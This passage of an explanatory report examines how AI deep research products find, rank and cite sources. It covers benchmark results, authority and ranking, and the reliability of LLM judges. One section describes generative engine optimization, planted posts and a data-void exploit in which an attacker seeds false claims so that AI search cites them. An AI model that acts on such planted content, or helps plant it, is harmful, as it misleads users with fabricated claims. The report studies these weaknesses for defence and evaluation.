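If the expert's median source has 200 citations and the system's has 25, document importance is 0.125. The table also shows citation precision, a looser test of support than usual because a source has to support only one claim in the sentence.

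| System | Reference coverage | Document importance | Relevance | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 18.7% | 12.4% | 62.9% | 39.9% |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.1% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 90.4% |
| o3 with search | 16.5% | 2.6% | 61.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with search | 13.1% | 0.8% | 58.3% | 70.1% |
| Human experts | 100% | 100% | 58.5% | about 90% |

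Every system cited less than a fifth of the important references, those that researchers in the field rely on. The systems' sources were about as relevant to the topic as the experts' were, so a reader who judged the bibliography by its titles would see little wrong with it.

The table is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and breadth. DeepScholar-ref, the researchers' own open-source system, had almost the same reference coverage as OpenAI's product and more than twice its citation precision. DeepScholar-ref filters and ranks its search results before writing.

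Better search would fix only part of the problem, because a report can cite the right paper and still leave out its most relevant finding. When Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref the important references directly, its reports still contained only about half of the essential facts in the experts' text. The version running on GPT-4.1 and Claude included 31% of those facts with its own search and at most 53% when given the references.

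These scores are less precise than they look. Eleven computer science PhD students checked the judge's labels, which matched their majority view on 65.9% of references. The students called about half of the references important, so guessing would have matched their view about half the time. The judge also missed nearly half of the references that the students considered important. Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), an August version of the results, gives OpenAI's product 22.8% for reference coverage and 17.6% for document importance. The product's other five scores match those in the paper, so the researchers probably rescored the same reports.

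Document importance also favors older work, because a paper from last month has had little time to collect citations. A system would therefore lower its score by citing an excellent new study.

A larger test of the same kind gives similar results with newer systems. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each citing 53 papers on average. The best of seven deep research products, o3, found 20.9% of the papers cited in the surveys, and 29.3% of the papers it listed were in the expert's survey. The best of three more recent agents, tested later, found 25.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the agents listing more papers, a smaller share of which were in the experts' surveys.

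Reference lists reflect their writers' habits and oversights, and some of the sources in them are interchangeable, so an agent that finds a fifth of the list has probably found more than a fifth of what a reader needs. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since DeepScholar-Bench is designed to exclude interchangeable sources and its scores are no higher.

### Recalling the facts in an expert's report

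Counting facts avoids the problem of interchangeable sources, since a report gets credit for a fact whichever source it comes from. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built the 132 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench II* from expert reviews and reports, and broke each task down into an average of 71 yes-or-no criteria. These criteria require specific content. For example, a report has to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match the workers' skills, rather than just give some reason for the loss.

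A language model drafted the criteria. Li and colleagues then tested them on the original article and made the model start again if the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for information or analysis. Experts spent more than 400 hours refining the remaining criteria.

OpenAI's o3 product recalled 40.0% of the required information, and Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research recalled 39.1%. Five other products scored between 33% and 35%, and Tongyi Deep Research scored 23%. All of these versions date from November 2025 or earlier. The same reports did very well on presentation, with OpenAI's scoring 89% and Gemini's 92%. Their clarity and organization make it hard to notice that more than half of the required information is missing.

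The task is harder than ordinary use in one respect. Li and colleagues told the systems not to read the original article and gave no credit for answers that cited it, whereas a real user would be glad if the system found an expert review of exactly their question.

The criteria also reflect one group of experts' view of what mattered. A report that answers the question with different but equally good data fails the criteria for the figures it didn't use. A report that misses 60% of the criteria could be missing many small details or one whole side of the question. *DRBench Pro* tries to separate these two cases by arranging its criteria in a tree of related facts, which gives one score for covering different directions and another for following each in depth.

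### Asking the same question ten times

Asking the same question repeatedly gives some idea of what a single report leaves out, even without a reference list to compare it with. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity question to Google's deep research agent ten times in April 2026. The median report had about 5,300 words and 79 different links.

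They compared each pair of reports using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The median overlap in links was just over 0.01, so two reports with 79 links each would have about two in common. The median was higher, at 0.12, for the things the reports mentioned, such as companies, hacking groups and software. A typical report mentioned 162 of these, and two such reports would share about 35.

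Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch one sample, mark and release the animals, catch another, and see how many are marked. Applied to the links, the estimate is:

citable pages ≈ 79 × 79 ÷ 2 ≈ 3,100

On this estimate, each report cites about 2.5% of the pages the agent might have cited. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that every page is equally likely to turn up. If some are much easier to find, the real number of pages is larger. It could also be smaller, because Pykälä and Kaski counted the same document at two addresses as two sources.

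A single run is therefore more like a small sample of the available pages than a survey of them. Even ten runs didn't exhaust the material. For most kinds of item, the number of new names kept rising almost steadily up to the tenth report. Hacking groups and countries were exceptions, probably because there are fewer well-known ones to mention.

This doesn't show that each report missed something important, because thousands of pages may discuss the same few facts, and a reader needs only one good source for each. The study also covers just one product and one broad question. The agent may have found similar pages each time but cited different ones.

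DeepSearchQA gives clearer evidence that single runs miss things that matter, because its questions have known answers. Gupta and colleagues found that the share of fully correct lists rose from 67% with one attempt to 75% with two and 86% with eight. If they counted a question as solved when any attempt succeeded, a user would still have to work out which list was complete. But the gain means that many failures came from chance differences between runs rather than a lack of ability.

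### Forty pages and one source

The number of links can also overstate how much evidence a report has. Suppose Port Arden's transport department announces in a press release that protected lanes cut cyclist injuries by 34 percent, and forty news sites publish the release with small changes. A report that cites all forty pages has forty supported statement-source pairs and perfect citation accuracy, but all its evidence comes from one department.

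Another report cites only eight sources: police crash records, hospital admissions, insurance claims, a count of cyclists, a survey of riders, an audit of the city's figures, and two university studies that collected their own data. It has much more breadth despite having far fewer citations. If the department left out crashes that nobody reported to the police, readers could find that out from the hospital records. If cycling fell by a third, they could see from the count that the lanes may have had no effect on safety. The forty news pages would repeat the department's figure in either case.

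Two sources are independent if an error in one wouldn't carry over to the other. Sources from different publishers can still share an error. If one of the university studies had used the police records instead of collecting its own data, the eight sources would contain only seven separate bodies of evidence.

The usual measures handle copied sources badly. Counting effective citations gives a report credit for all forty copies, and DeepTRACE's source necessity metric penalizes independent confirmation as well as copying. None of the forty pages would count as important under DeepScholar-Bench's definition, because any of them could replace another, even though the report needs one of them.

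Counting the necessary queries is a more accurate measure, because one search could find all forty news pages, while the hospital records and the cyclist count would probably each need a separate search. Copies also make repeated runs harder to compare. Two reports could each cite twenty copies of the press release and share no links, even though they rely on the same evidence.

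## Why is it hard for these systems to recognise an authoritative source?

Search tools look for relevant sources, meaning those whose content closely matches the question or statement. Forty copies of the same press release are all equally relevant by this measure. Authority is how well placed a source is to establish the particular statement that cites it. Software can estimate relevance from the text alone, but authority depends on who wrote the page, how they know what they wrote, and what the report uses the page to show.

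*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions of Anthropic's research product consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic. The agents passed over better sources that ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. OpenAI described much the same weakness in its launch warning about rumors.

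### How a page gets into a report

Most search tools start with a keyword score, an embedding score or both. A keyword score counts how many of the query's words appear in a page and gives more weight to rare words. For an embedding score, a neural network turns the query q and a passage d into two lists of numbers. The program multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

similarity(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

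Texts with similar meanings should get a high similarity score even if they share few words, but long documents need to be split up before they are scored. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) split web pages into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and kept only the window most similar to the question. The model did not see the rest of the page, even if it explained where the figures came from.

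A second model, called a reranker, then reads the query alongside each of the best passages and reorders them. It is slower than the first stage but usually better at judging whether a passage answers the question. Finally, the writing model receives a list of titles, addresses and extracts, and chooses which pages to open or cite. It could take the publisher into account, but it can only choose among the pages the earlier stages passed on.

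Suppose a user asks, "Do protected bike lanes reduce cyclist injuries in Port Arden?" These scores are invented and run from 0 to 1:

| Page | Keyword score | Embedding score | Average | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm's "Do Protected Bike Lanes Reduce Injuries in Port Arden?" | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Bike shop's blog | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| News story about the city's press release | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
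| City's "Annual Collision Summary" (PDF) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The PDF ranks last because it uses the terms "pedal-cycle casualties" and "segregated facilities", and its most useful passage is a table. The reranker moves the news story above the blog but leaves the PDF in fourth place. If the system opens only the top three pages, it misses the only one with the original data, even though the other three may all have taken their figure from it.

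Every stage here worked as designed. Commercial systems don't publish their ranking formulas. Those that call a general search engine also benefit from whatever measures of reputation that engine uses, so real rankings can be better than this one.

### Counting endorsements instead

Web search engines had the same problem in the 1990s, when a page could rank well by repeating the words people searched for. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, responded with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages give it:

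PR(p) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × Σ [PR(q) ÷ L(q)]

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page links to many others.

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, proposed a method that starts from a particular query. It takes the pages that match the query, adds the pages linked to them in either direction, and gives every page two scores:

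authority(p) = sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to p

hub(p) = sum of the authority scores of the pages that p links to

A good hub, such as a university's reading list on road safety, links to good authorities. The program recalculates the hub and authority scores, rescaling them each time, until they settle. Under either method, the city's awkwardly worded PDF could still outrank the content farm, because researchers, journalists and cycling groups link to it.

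Links measure endorsement, and people can manufacture endorsements. The owner of fifty content farms can link each one to the other forty-nine. Honest links are also an imperfect guide. People link to pages that are funny or outrageous as well as ones that are right, and links take time to build up, so an injury report published yesterday may have none.

### One page, several degrees of authority

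A page can be the best source for one statement and a poor source for another, so even a perfect measure of a site's reputation would leave much of the problem unsolved.

| Statement | Well-placed source | Weaker source |
|---|---|---|
| The city announced a 34 percent fall in cyclist injuries | The city's press release | A blog post about the announcement |
| Cyclist injuries fell by 34 percent | Police and hospital records | The city's press release |
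| The lanes caused the fall | A study comparing similar streets with and without lanes | Police and hospital records |
| Most shop owners oppose the lanes | A survey of shop owners | One shop owner's blog |

The press release is authoritative for what the city announced, but it is weaker evidence that the lanes work, because the city has an interest in showing that they do. Similarly, a company's website is authoritative for what the company announced but weak evidence that its product works. A single reliability score for the city's website can't capture this difference, because the site may host both the press release and the collision data.

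A source's authority also changes with time. Wan and colleagues found web pages that gave opposite answers to whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction. One described a population that had plummeted, and another described one that was growing. The right answer depends partly on when each page was written, so a system that drops the publication date while taking notes lacks information it needs to choose between them.

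A primary source, such as a dataset or the text of a law, is usually the safest for a specific fact, because each retelling can introduce an error. But it isn't always the best source. A single trial is authoritative for its own results, but a review of thirty trials is better evidence of whether a treatment works.

On disputed questions, there may be no source that settles the matter. One passage in the data that Wan and colleagues collected covers a plan by the World Health Organization's cancer agency to list the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. It quotes the head of the International Sweeteners Association, an industry group, who called the review unscientific in its scope. That person is an excellent source for the industry's position but a poor one for whether aspartame causes cancer. A report on the dispute needs a well-placed source for each position rather than the single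 most trusted page.

### What language models find convincing

Wan and colleagues tested how models answer questions when web pages conflict. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and Google to find real passages arguing each side. For one model, the test used 238 questions and 2,208 passages. In each contest, the model read one passage from each side and answered yes or no. A passage's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model's answer matched the passage's.

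For every model except GPT-4, a passage's win rate rose strongly with its embedding similarity to the question. Readability made no difference. The researchers then had an older Claude model edit the passages. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or a slightly negative one, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!"

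These results are mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and the strongest was the exception, so newer ones may rely less on similarity. The researchers also left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models couldn't tell a medical journal from a content farm. A model that ignores references it can't open isn't obviously making a mistake.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the missing part, which is how models react when they do know the source. They used invented people, buildings and organizations, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, first without sources and then with one table credited to, for example, a civil registry and the other to a social media user. The measure is how much the labels changed the model's answer:

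source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. All the models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

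These models do favour authoritative sources to some extent, but Schuster and colleagues could reverse that preference by repeating the less credible source's information. This is a serious weakness for a research system, which often collects many pages with the same origin. If a dozen content farms copy a wrong figure from the bike shop's blog, the repetition could outweigh the city's own records. The researchers used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

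Most models also usually chose one of the values, even though nothing in the tables could establish which was right and "Can't be answered" was an option. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related fault, in which a language model used unreliable evidence in its answers but its confidence did not reflect how unreliable that evidence was.

A preference for known names can also distort which sources a model selects when the publishers are real. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' selection of news stories shifted noticeably when researchers swapped the publisher names but left the stories unchanged. Most of the models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets by name, while smaller models had weaker preferences. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar pattern in a fact-checking test, where ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited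 the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News or the New York Post. Preferring established newspapers may often lead to better sources, but a model may also pass over an accurate story because of its publisher.

Machine-written text may have an advantage too. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which models favoured text generated by a language model when two passages conflicted. If that holds for current systems, a content farm that automates its writing gets pages that cost almost nothing to produce and that models are more likely to favour.

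### Famous papers and obscure ones

In academic research, the nearest thing to a link is a citation from another paper, and models appear to have absorbed the biases in how researchers cite. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba et al., 2025) analyzed about 275,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers and found that the model consistently favored highly cited work. An earlier paper from the same group, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), found that this bias was stronger in models than in the researchers whose papers they were given.

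Those models were suggesting references from memory, and a famous paper appears in the training text far more often than an obscure one. Systems that search can have the opposite problem. On DeepScholar-Bench, the systems' sources had far fewer citations than the experts' did. A likely reason, given by Tay in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, is that search tools based on meaning, such as Elicit and SciSpace, often give citation counts little or no weight. A system that recalls references from memory will therefore tend to favour well-known papers, while one that searches by meaning may miss them.

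### What the products actually cite

Authority is hard to audit because reviewers can disagree about which source is best. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism avoided this problem by choosing questions with a definite answer. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the center took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers. It asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. The correct source was the original article, which appeared in the first three Google results for each excerpt.

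The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, according to Search Engine Land, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some cited copied or syndicated versions instead of the original. Some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, so a tool may only have been able to reach the copy. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations. All of these products are now well out of date.

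Newer systems can still differ widely in the sources they retrieve. Rao and colleagues found that, on the ExpertQA questions, Reddit supplied 18.2% of the links returned by GPT-5.1's search tool and under 1% of those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reddit is a reasonable source for how cyclists feel about a new lane or which software bug people keep hitting, but a poor one for drug doses.

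A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that several models had recommended the street food in a small-town square that didn't exist. The only trace of the square was an old Reddit comment that had misspelled the name of a real place. The Reddit comment matched the question almost perfectly, and nothing else on the web contradicted it. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the experiments.

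### Pages written for AI to cite

Businesses have noticed that AI assistants choose sources this way. Writing pages so that these assistants will retrieve and cite them is called generative engine optimization (GEO). A GEO page only has to be among the pages the assistant retrieves, as *GEOHunter* (2026) explains, while a page made for an ordinary search engine has to rank near the top and attract a click. The writer of a GEO page can therefore post it on a platform the assistant already treats as reliable instead of building a site with its own reputation. Posting similar claims from many accounts raises the chance that one of them is retrieved. These posts can change the assistant's answers even if almost no humans read them.

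*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested how easily planted posts end up cited in AI search answers. The researchers made up ten harmless topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese platforms, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search platforms three questions per topic every day for a week. For an invented abstract concept, more than a third of the 210 answers used the posts, on six of the ten platforms. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the planted posts most widely, and DeepSeek never cited them. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), which may describe the same experiment, reports more mixed results. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics were not cited.

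Planting a claim was easier in these tests than it would be in a real campaign. The researchers counted a topic as a success if even one answer in the week cited a post or repeated its content. The topics were also fictional, so no better source existed to compete with the planted posts. Researchers call this lack of sources a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how someone could create one on purpose. An attacker publishes a false claim about a real event, for example that small aircraft are always red at the Singapore Airshow, and spreads the idea on social media so that people ask an assistant about it. Their questions then contain the attacker's wording, so the attacker's page is the best match.

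Established markets have plenty of competing pages, and content written for AI may still do well there. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) reports on a test of two Perplexity search models, Sonar and Sonar Pro. Each named the five best products in 380 software categories, and together they gave 7,534 citations. These were the most cited sites, along with two more from a network that Trellner Research investigated:

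| Site | Citations | Popularity rank among websites |
|---|---|---|
| g2.com | 291 | 4,027 |
| reddit.com | 261 | 105 |
| guideflow.com | 194 | 177,039 |
| gartner.com | 158 | 1,766 |
| zapier.com | 82 | 2,919 |
| wifitalents.com | 71 | 105,281 |
| worldmetrics.org | 60 | 104,737 |
| gitnux.org | 50 | 42,759 |

Guideflow sells interactive product demos and competes in none of the 380 categories, but the models cited its marketing blog in 96 of them. Wifitalents, Worldmetrics and Gitnux appear to have one operator, since they share a page template and a pair of name servers. Together they have published 215,128 "best software" pages. Gitnux describes itself as an independent market research company, and its homepage is titled "Facts & Grounding Page". Grounding is the industry's word for giving a model retrieved text to answer from, so the title appears to be aimed at AI systems rather than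 software buyers. Anyone on the web can claim to be an independent research company, which limits what the experiments with source labels can show, because the civil registry in those tests really was a registry.

The three sites supplied only 2.4% of the citations. Trellner Research puts more weight on the 59.8% of citations that went to sites outside the 100,000 most popular. That is weak evidence of bad sourcing, because the maker of a museum catalog program is unlikely to have a popular website, but its site is still the best source for what the program does.

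A second audit of the same two models came out on the same day, 2 September 2026. Haus Research asked 310 factual questions about 210 technology companies and checked whether each cited page contained any of the figures in the sentence that cited it. According to a summary by TechFeed, 34.7% of 1,826 citations failed, partly because many led to paid databases such as PitchBook that most readers can't open. A citation could also fail when it led to the right site. In one case, Sonar gave $20 a month as the price of the cheapest paid plan from Vercel, a web hosting company, and cited a page of Vercel's own documentation that names the plans but doesn't give that price.

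Haus Research also compared how often the systems linked to companies' official sites. These sites made up 36.4% of the links from GPT-4.1 with web search and 23.4% of Perplexity's. But GPT-4.1 gave only about 2 links per answer, while Perplexity gave nearly 10. Perplexity was therefore less selective but still gave readers more official links per answer, roughly 2.3 compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.1. Readers had to find those links among seven or eight others.

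There are reasons to doubt both audits. Commenters on Hacker News reported that someone had registered the two firms' web addresses only the day before, that the sites looked almost identical, and that the same person had submitted both reports to the forum. They couldn't find the listed staff on LinkedIn. The figures may still be right, and Haus Research published its data for others to check. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the two reports as a single source of unknown reliability.

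That caution can disappear in coverage of the audits. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) presents them as the work of two independent research teams. It also calls the three-site network the third-largest source behind Perplexity's recommendations, but Guideflow is third in Trellner Research's own table. An assistant that found the article but not the original would have a relevant, well-written page with a working link, but the page would contain a false statement.

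### Lists of good and bad sites

Wan and colleagues suggest limiting retrieval to trustworthy sources. This can work well for a narrow subject. A hospital, for example, could restrict its assistant to national guidelines and a few dozen journals, which would keep content farm pages from reaching the model.

The software has to enforce the list of approved sources, because models don't reliably follow one in their instructions. The 2025 fact-checking test gave the models ten news outlets to cite. About 25% of ChatGPT's outputs, 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's cited a source outside the list or no source. Some of the substitutes were respectable, such as Reuters and the US Centers for Disease Control, which suggests the models were sometimes ignoring the list to find a better source.

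The main argument against approved lists is that they can exclude sources that are often the only ones with the information. A list for a question about bike lanes might include government sites, national newspapers and journals. It would then exclude a cycling group that counted riders at dawn for two years, a neighborhood newspaper that noticed the city had changed its definition of an injury, and a site for recent immigrants who deliver food by bike. A new site also stays off the list until someone reviews it.

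Replacing the list with a popularity threshold doesn't help much. If Perplexity had accepted only the 100,000 most popular sites, it would have lost about 60% of the citations in Trellner Research's test, including many from small companies describing their own products. The rule would have excluded Guideflow and, narrowly, Wifitalents and Worldmetrics, but not Gitnux.

A block list does the opposite, admitting every site except those known to be unreliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, sells a continuously updated list of AI content farms. In October 2025, one of these farms falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer, though Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. Block lists are much less likely to exclude small and new sites, but they are always out of date because an operator can register a new address in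 minutes. Neither kind of list stops a planted post on YouTube or another platform that is too useful to block.

### Citation counts and instructions

A system can also rank academic papers by how often other papers cite them. Undermind, an academic research assistant, uses a method similar to Kleinberg's. According to Tay, it finds the papers relevant to the question, then looks for the works those papers cite most. This finds a field's foundational works better than a raw citation count, because a paper's fame in another field doesn't count.

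A system can't use citations to find the newest work, however. A trial published last month has no citations, even if it overturns earlier findings, and work in small fields and less widely read languages receives fewer citations. Undermind partly makes up for this with a separate list of papers that cite the foundational works but fell outside the search. Citations also don't distinguish approval from criticism, so a paper that hundreds of researchers have tried to refute can look authoritative.

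Instructions about source quality take less work than a list and are more flexible. Anthropic's engineers reported that adding guidance on judging sources to their agents' prompts helped with the content farm problem, though they gave no figures. Unlike a list, an instruction can adapt to the statement, for example by telling the model to use a company's site for prices and look elsewhere for evidence that the product works. But it relies on the model's judgment, which tends to favour repetition and familiar names. It also can't help with the city's PDF if the search ranked it fourth and passed on only three results. A system has to search for that kind of document deliberately, perhaps with a second query that uses a traffic engineer's terms.

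### Searching only academic papers

Tay, who writes about academic search tools, argues that these tools avoid much of this trouble by limiting what they can retrieve. Undermind, Elicit and SciSpace search databases of scholarly work, so they can't retrieve a content farm's pages unless those pages are indexed as papers. The databases also make it easy to check that a cited paper exists, which is why these tools almost never invent references. Tay recommends them over the general deep research products for academic work.

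Restricting the index to scholarly sources does not remove the problem. The index still contains both weak preliminary studies and careful reviews, and the system has to decide which can establish the statement.

The indexes have gaps as well. Semantic Scholar, the database behind Undermind, has patchy coverage of textbooks and scholarly books, and academic tools generally can't read papers behind a paywall. One of Tay's readers found that OpenAI's general product did better on humanities subjects because so much of the important work there is in books. For the bike lane question, an academic index might contain both university studies but would lack the police crash records and the city's collision summary. Tay would like these tools to search academic databases first and then run a thorough web search for what the databases lack, but the web search would bring content farms back into that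 part of the report.

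## Can automatic checks of citations be trusted?

Automatic checks can usually tell a system with good citations from one with bad ones, but the percentages they produce can be off by ten points or more. Most of the accuracy figures so far came from an LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether a source supports a statement. In the main comparisons with people, the judge's verdict differed from the human one in an eighth to almost half of cases, and sometimes the human verdict was the wrong one.

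### What the judge sees

An LLM judge receives instructions, a statement and some text from the cited page. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for its judge, which builds on the pipeline from the search-depth experiment. The judge assesses relevance and support in separate requests, answering each with a 1 or a 0 and a short reason. In one example, the statement calls a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, a finite sum of terms and cites a free calculus textbook. The citation passes on relevance but fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

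That is an easy case, with one short statement and one page that contradicts it. Many errors happen because the judge gets the wrong material or because the right answer is neither yes nor no.

Automatic checks sometimes fail to retrieve a page's text. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and looked up every reference they gave. The first attempt counted a reference as fabricated even when the lookup failed only because the database was limiting requests, which inflated the number of fabrications more than tenfold. Jeong corrected this by retrying the failed lookups and counting only the references whose records were missing.

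The text can also be incomplete, as in the search-depth experiment, where the relevance judge got only the start of each page. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) save money in a similar way in *LiveResearchBench*. Their judge checks the title or the first few hundred tokens and stops if the page seems off topic. A city's statistical yearbook that first mentions cyclists on page 60 could fail this check because its foreword seems unrelated.

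Tables and PDFs cause a related problem, because converting them to plain text can destroy the layout. Suppose Port Arden's collision summary has a table with years across the top and types of road user down the side. The judge may receive a string of numbers with nothing connecting 224 to cyclists or 2020. It could reasonably reject the citation based on that text, although a person looking at the table would accept it in seconds. None of the validation studies discussed here measures how often this happens, which is a serious gap because official statistics often come in tables and PDFs.

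The statement may also lose its context. About 11% of the claims that Jeong's software first extracted were just pieces of a reference, and the judge tended to mark them as unsupported. Even a complete sentence can be unclear on its own. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a comparison of human and LLM judges by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), includes an answer about Taylor Swift with the sentence "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John'". The previous sentence names John Mayer, but a judge that gets only the quoted sentence can't tell which relationship it refers to.

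### Partial support

Many citations support only part of a statement. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that events such as Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers still resonate, though racial inequality remains a concern. The cited passage mentions Robinson and racism in soccer but doesn't cover everything in the sentence, so the label is "partial support". A judge limited to yes or no would have to count this citation as either supporting the whole sentence or not supporting it at all.

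Whether partial support counts as a pass or a failure can matter more than any other choice. In Jeong's audit, the main judge rated 37.4% of citations as fully supported, 46.7% as partially supported and 15.9% as unsupported. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as a pass and 63% if it doesn't.

Statements that draw on several sources are especially likely to get a partial verdict. The TREC evaluations check only the first source cited for each sentence, so a sentence that needs two can't earn full support. Wang and colleagues check every source but expect each one to support the claim on its own. If a claim has five citations and two of them don't support it, they count two errors, even if the other three are enough to support it.

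### A working link to the wrong paper

Checking whether a link opens avoids all these judgments, but Jeong's results show how much it misses. Three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) used ten biomedical databases and gave 4,863 citations, mostly as record numbers in PubMed, an index of medical papers. Only about 35, or 0.7%, led to nothing.

In one answer, a model wrote that a vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but the record number it cited belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. The citation would pass both a link check and a fact-check of the claim, so a checker would have to compare the claim with the cited paper to find the mistake.

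The main judge, GLM-5.1, classified 15.9% of the citations to real papers as not supporting their claims. The rate was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6. Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations, but the category also includes papers on the right topic that don't establish the claim, so not all are as irrelevant as the eye study.

A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the overall figure at 10.6%. One person without medical training then checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed about. That person rejected 6 of them, Opus rejected 11, and GLM-5.1 rejected 18. The judges may have been too strict, or the person may have accepted papers just because they were on the right topic. Until medical experts check a sample, "roughly 10% to 16%, according to language models" is a fairer summary than 15.9%.

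### How often judges agree with people

The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the institute's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts.

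| Verdict | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The two gave the same verdict for 56% of the pairs. Some of that agreement is luck, which researchers remove with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both had given verdicts at random in the proportions above, they would have agreed 34% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a judge for a different task that agreed with people 86.7% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.50.

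GPT-4o was also more generous than the assessors. If full support earns one point and partial support half a point, the assessors' verdicts average 53% and GPT-4o's average 64%. But the two ranked the 45 systems similarly, so GPT-4o's verdicts can still be useful for comparing systems. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was at least 0.79, which means that they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

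On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the verdict may have helped them notice things they would have missed, or they may have deferred to it. Either way, labels that people make by correcting a model's answers aren't independent of the model.

Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For those from the first set of topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or marked "partial support" when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. The assessors overlooked facts in the middle of passages and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. One assessor marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they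 dated, although the passage gives both ages.

A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o on these disputed pairs much more often than the third person did. Language models seem to judge in similar ways, so agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Narrower questions get better answers

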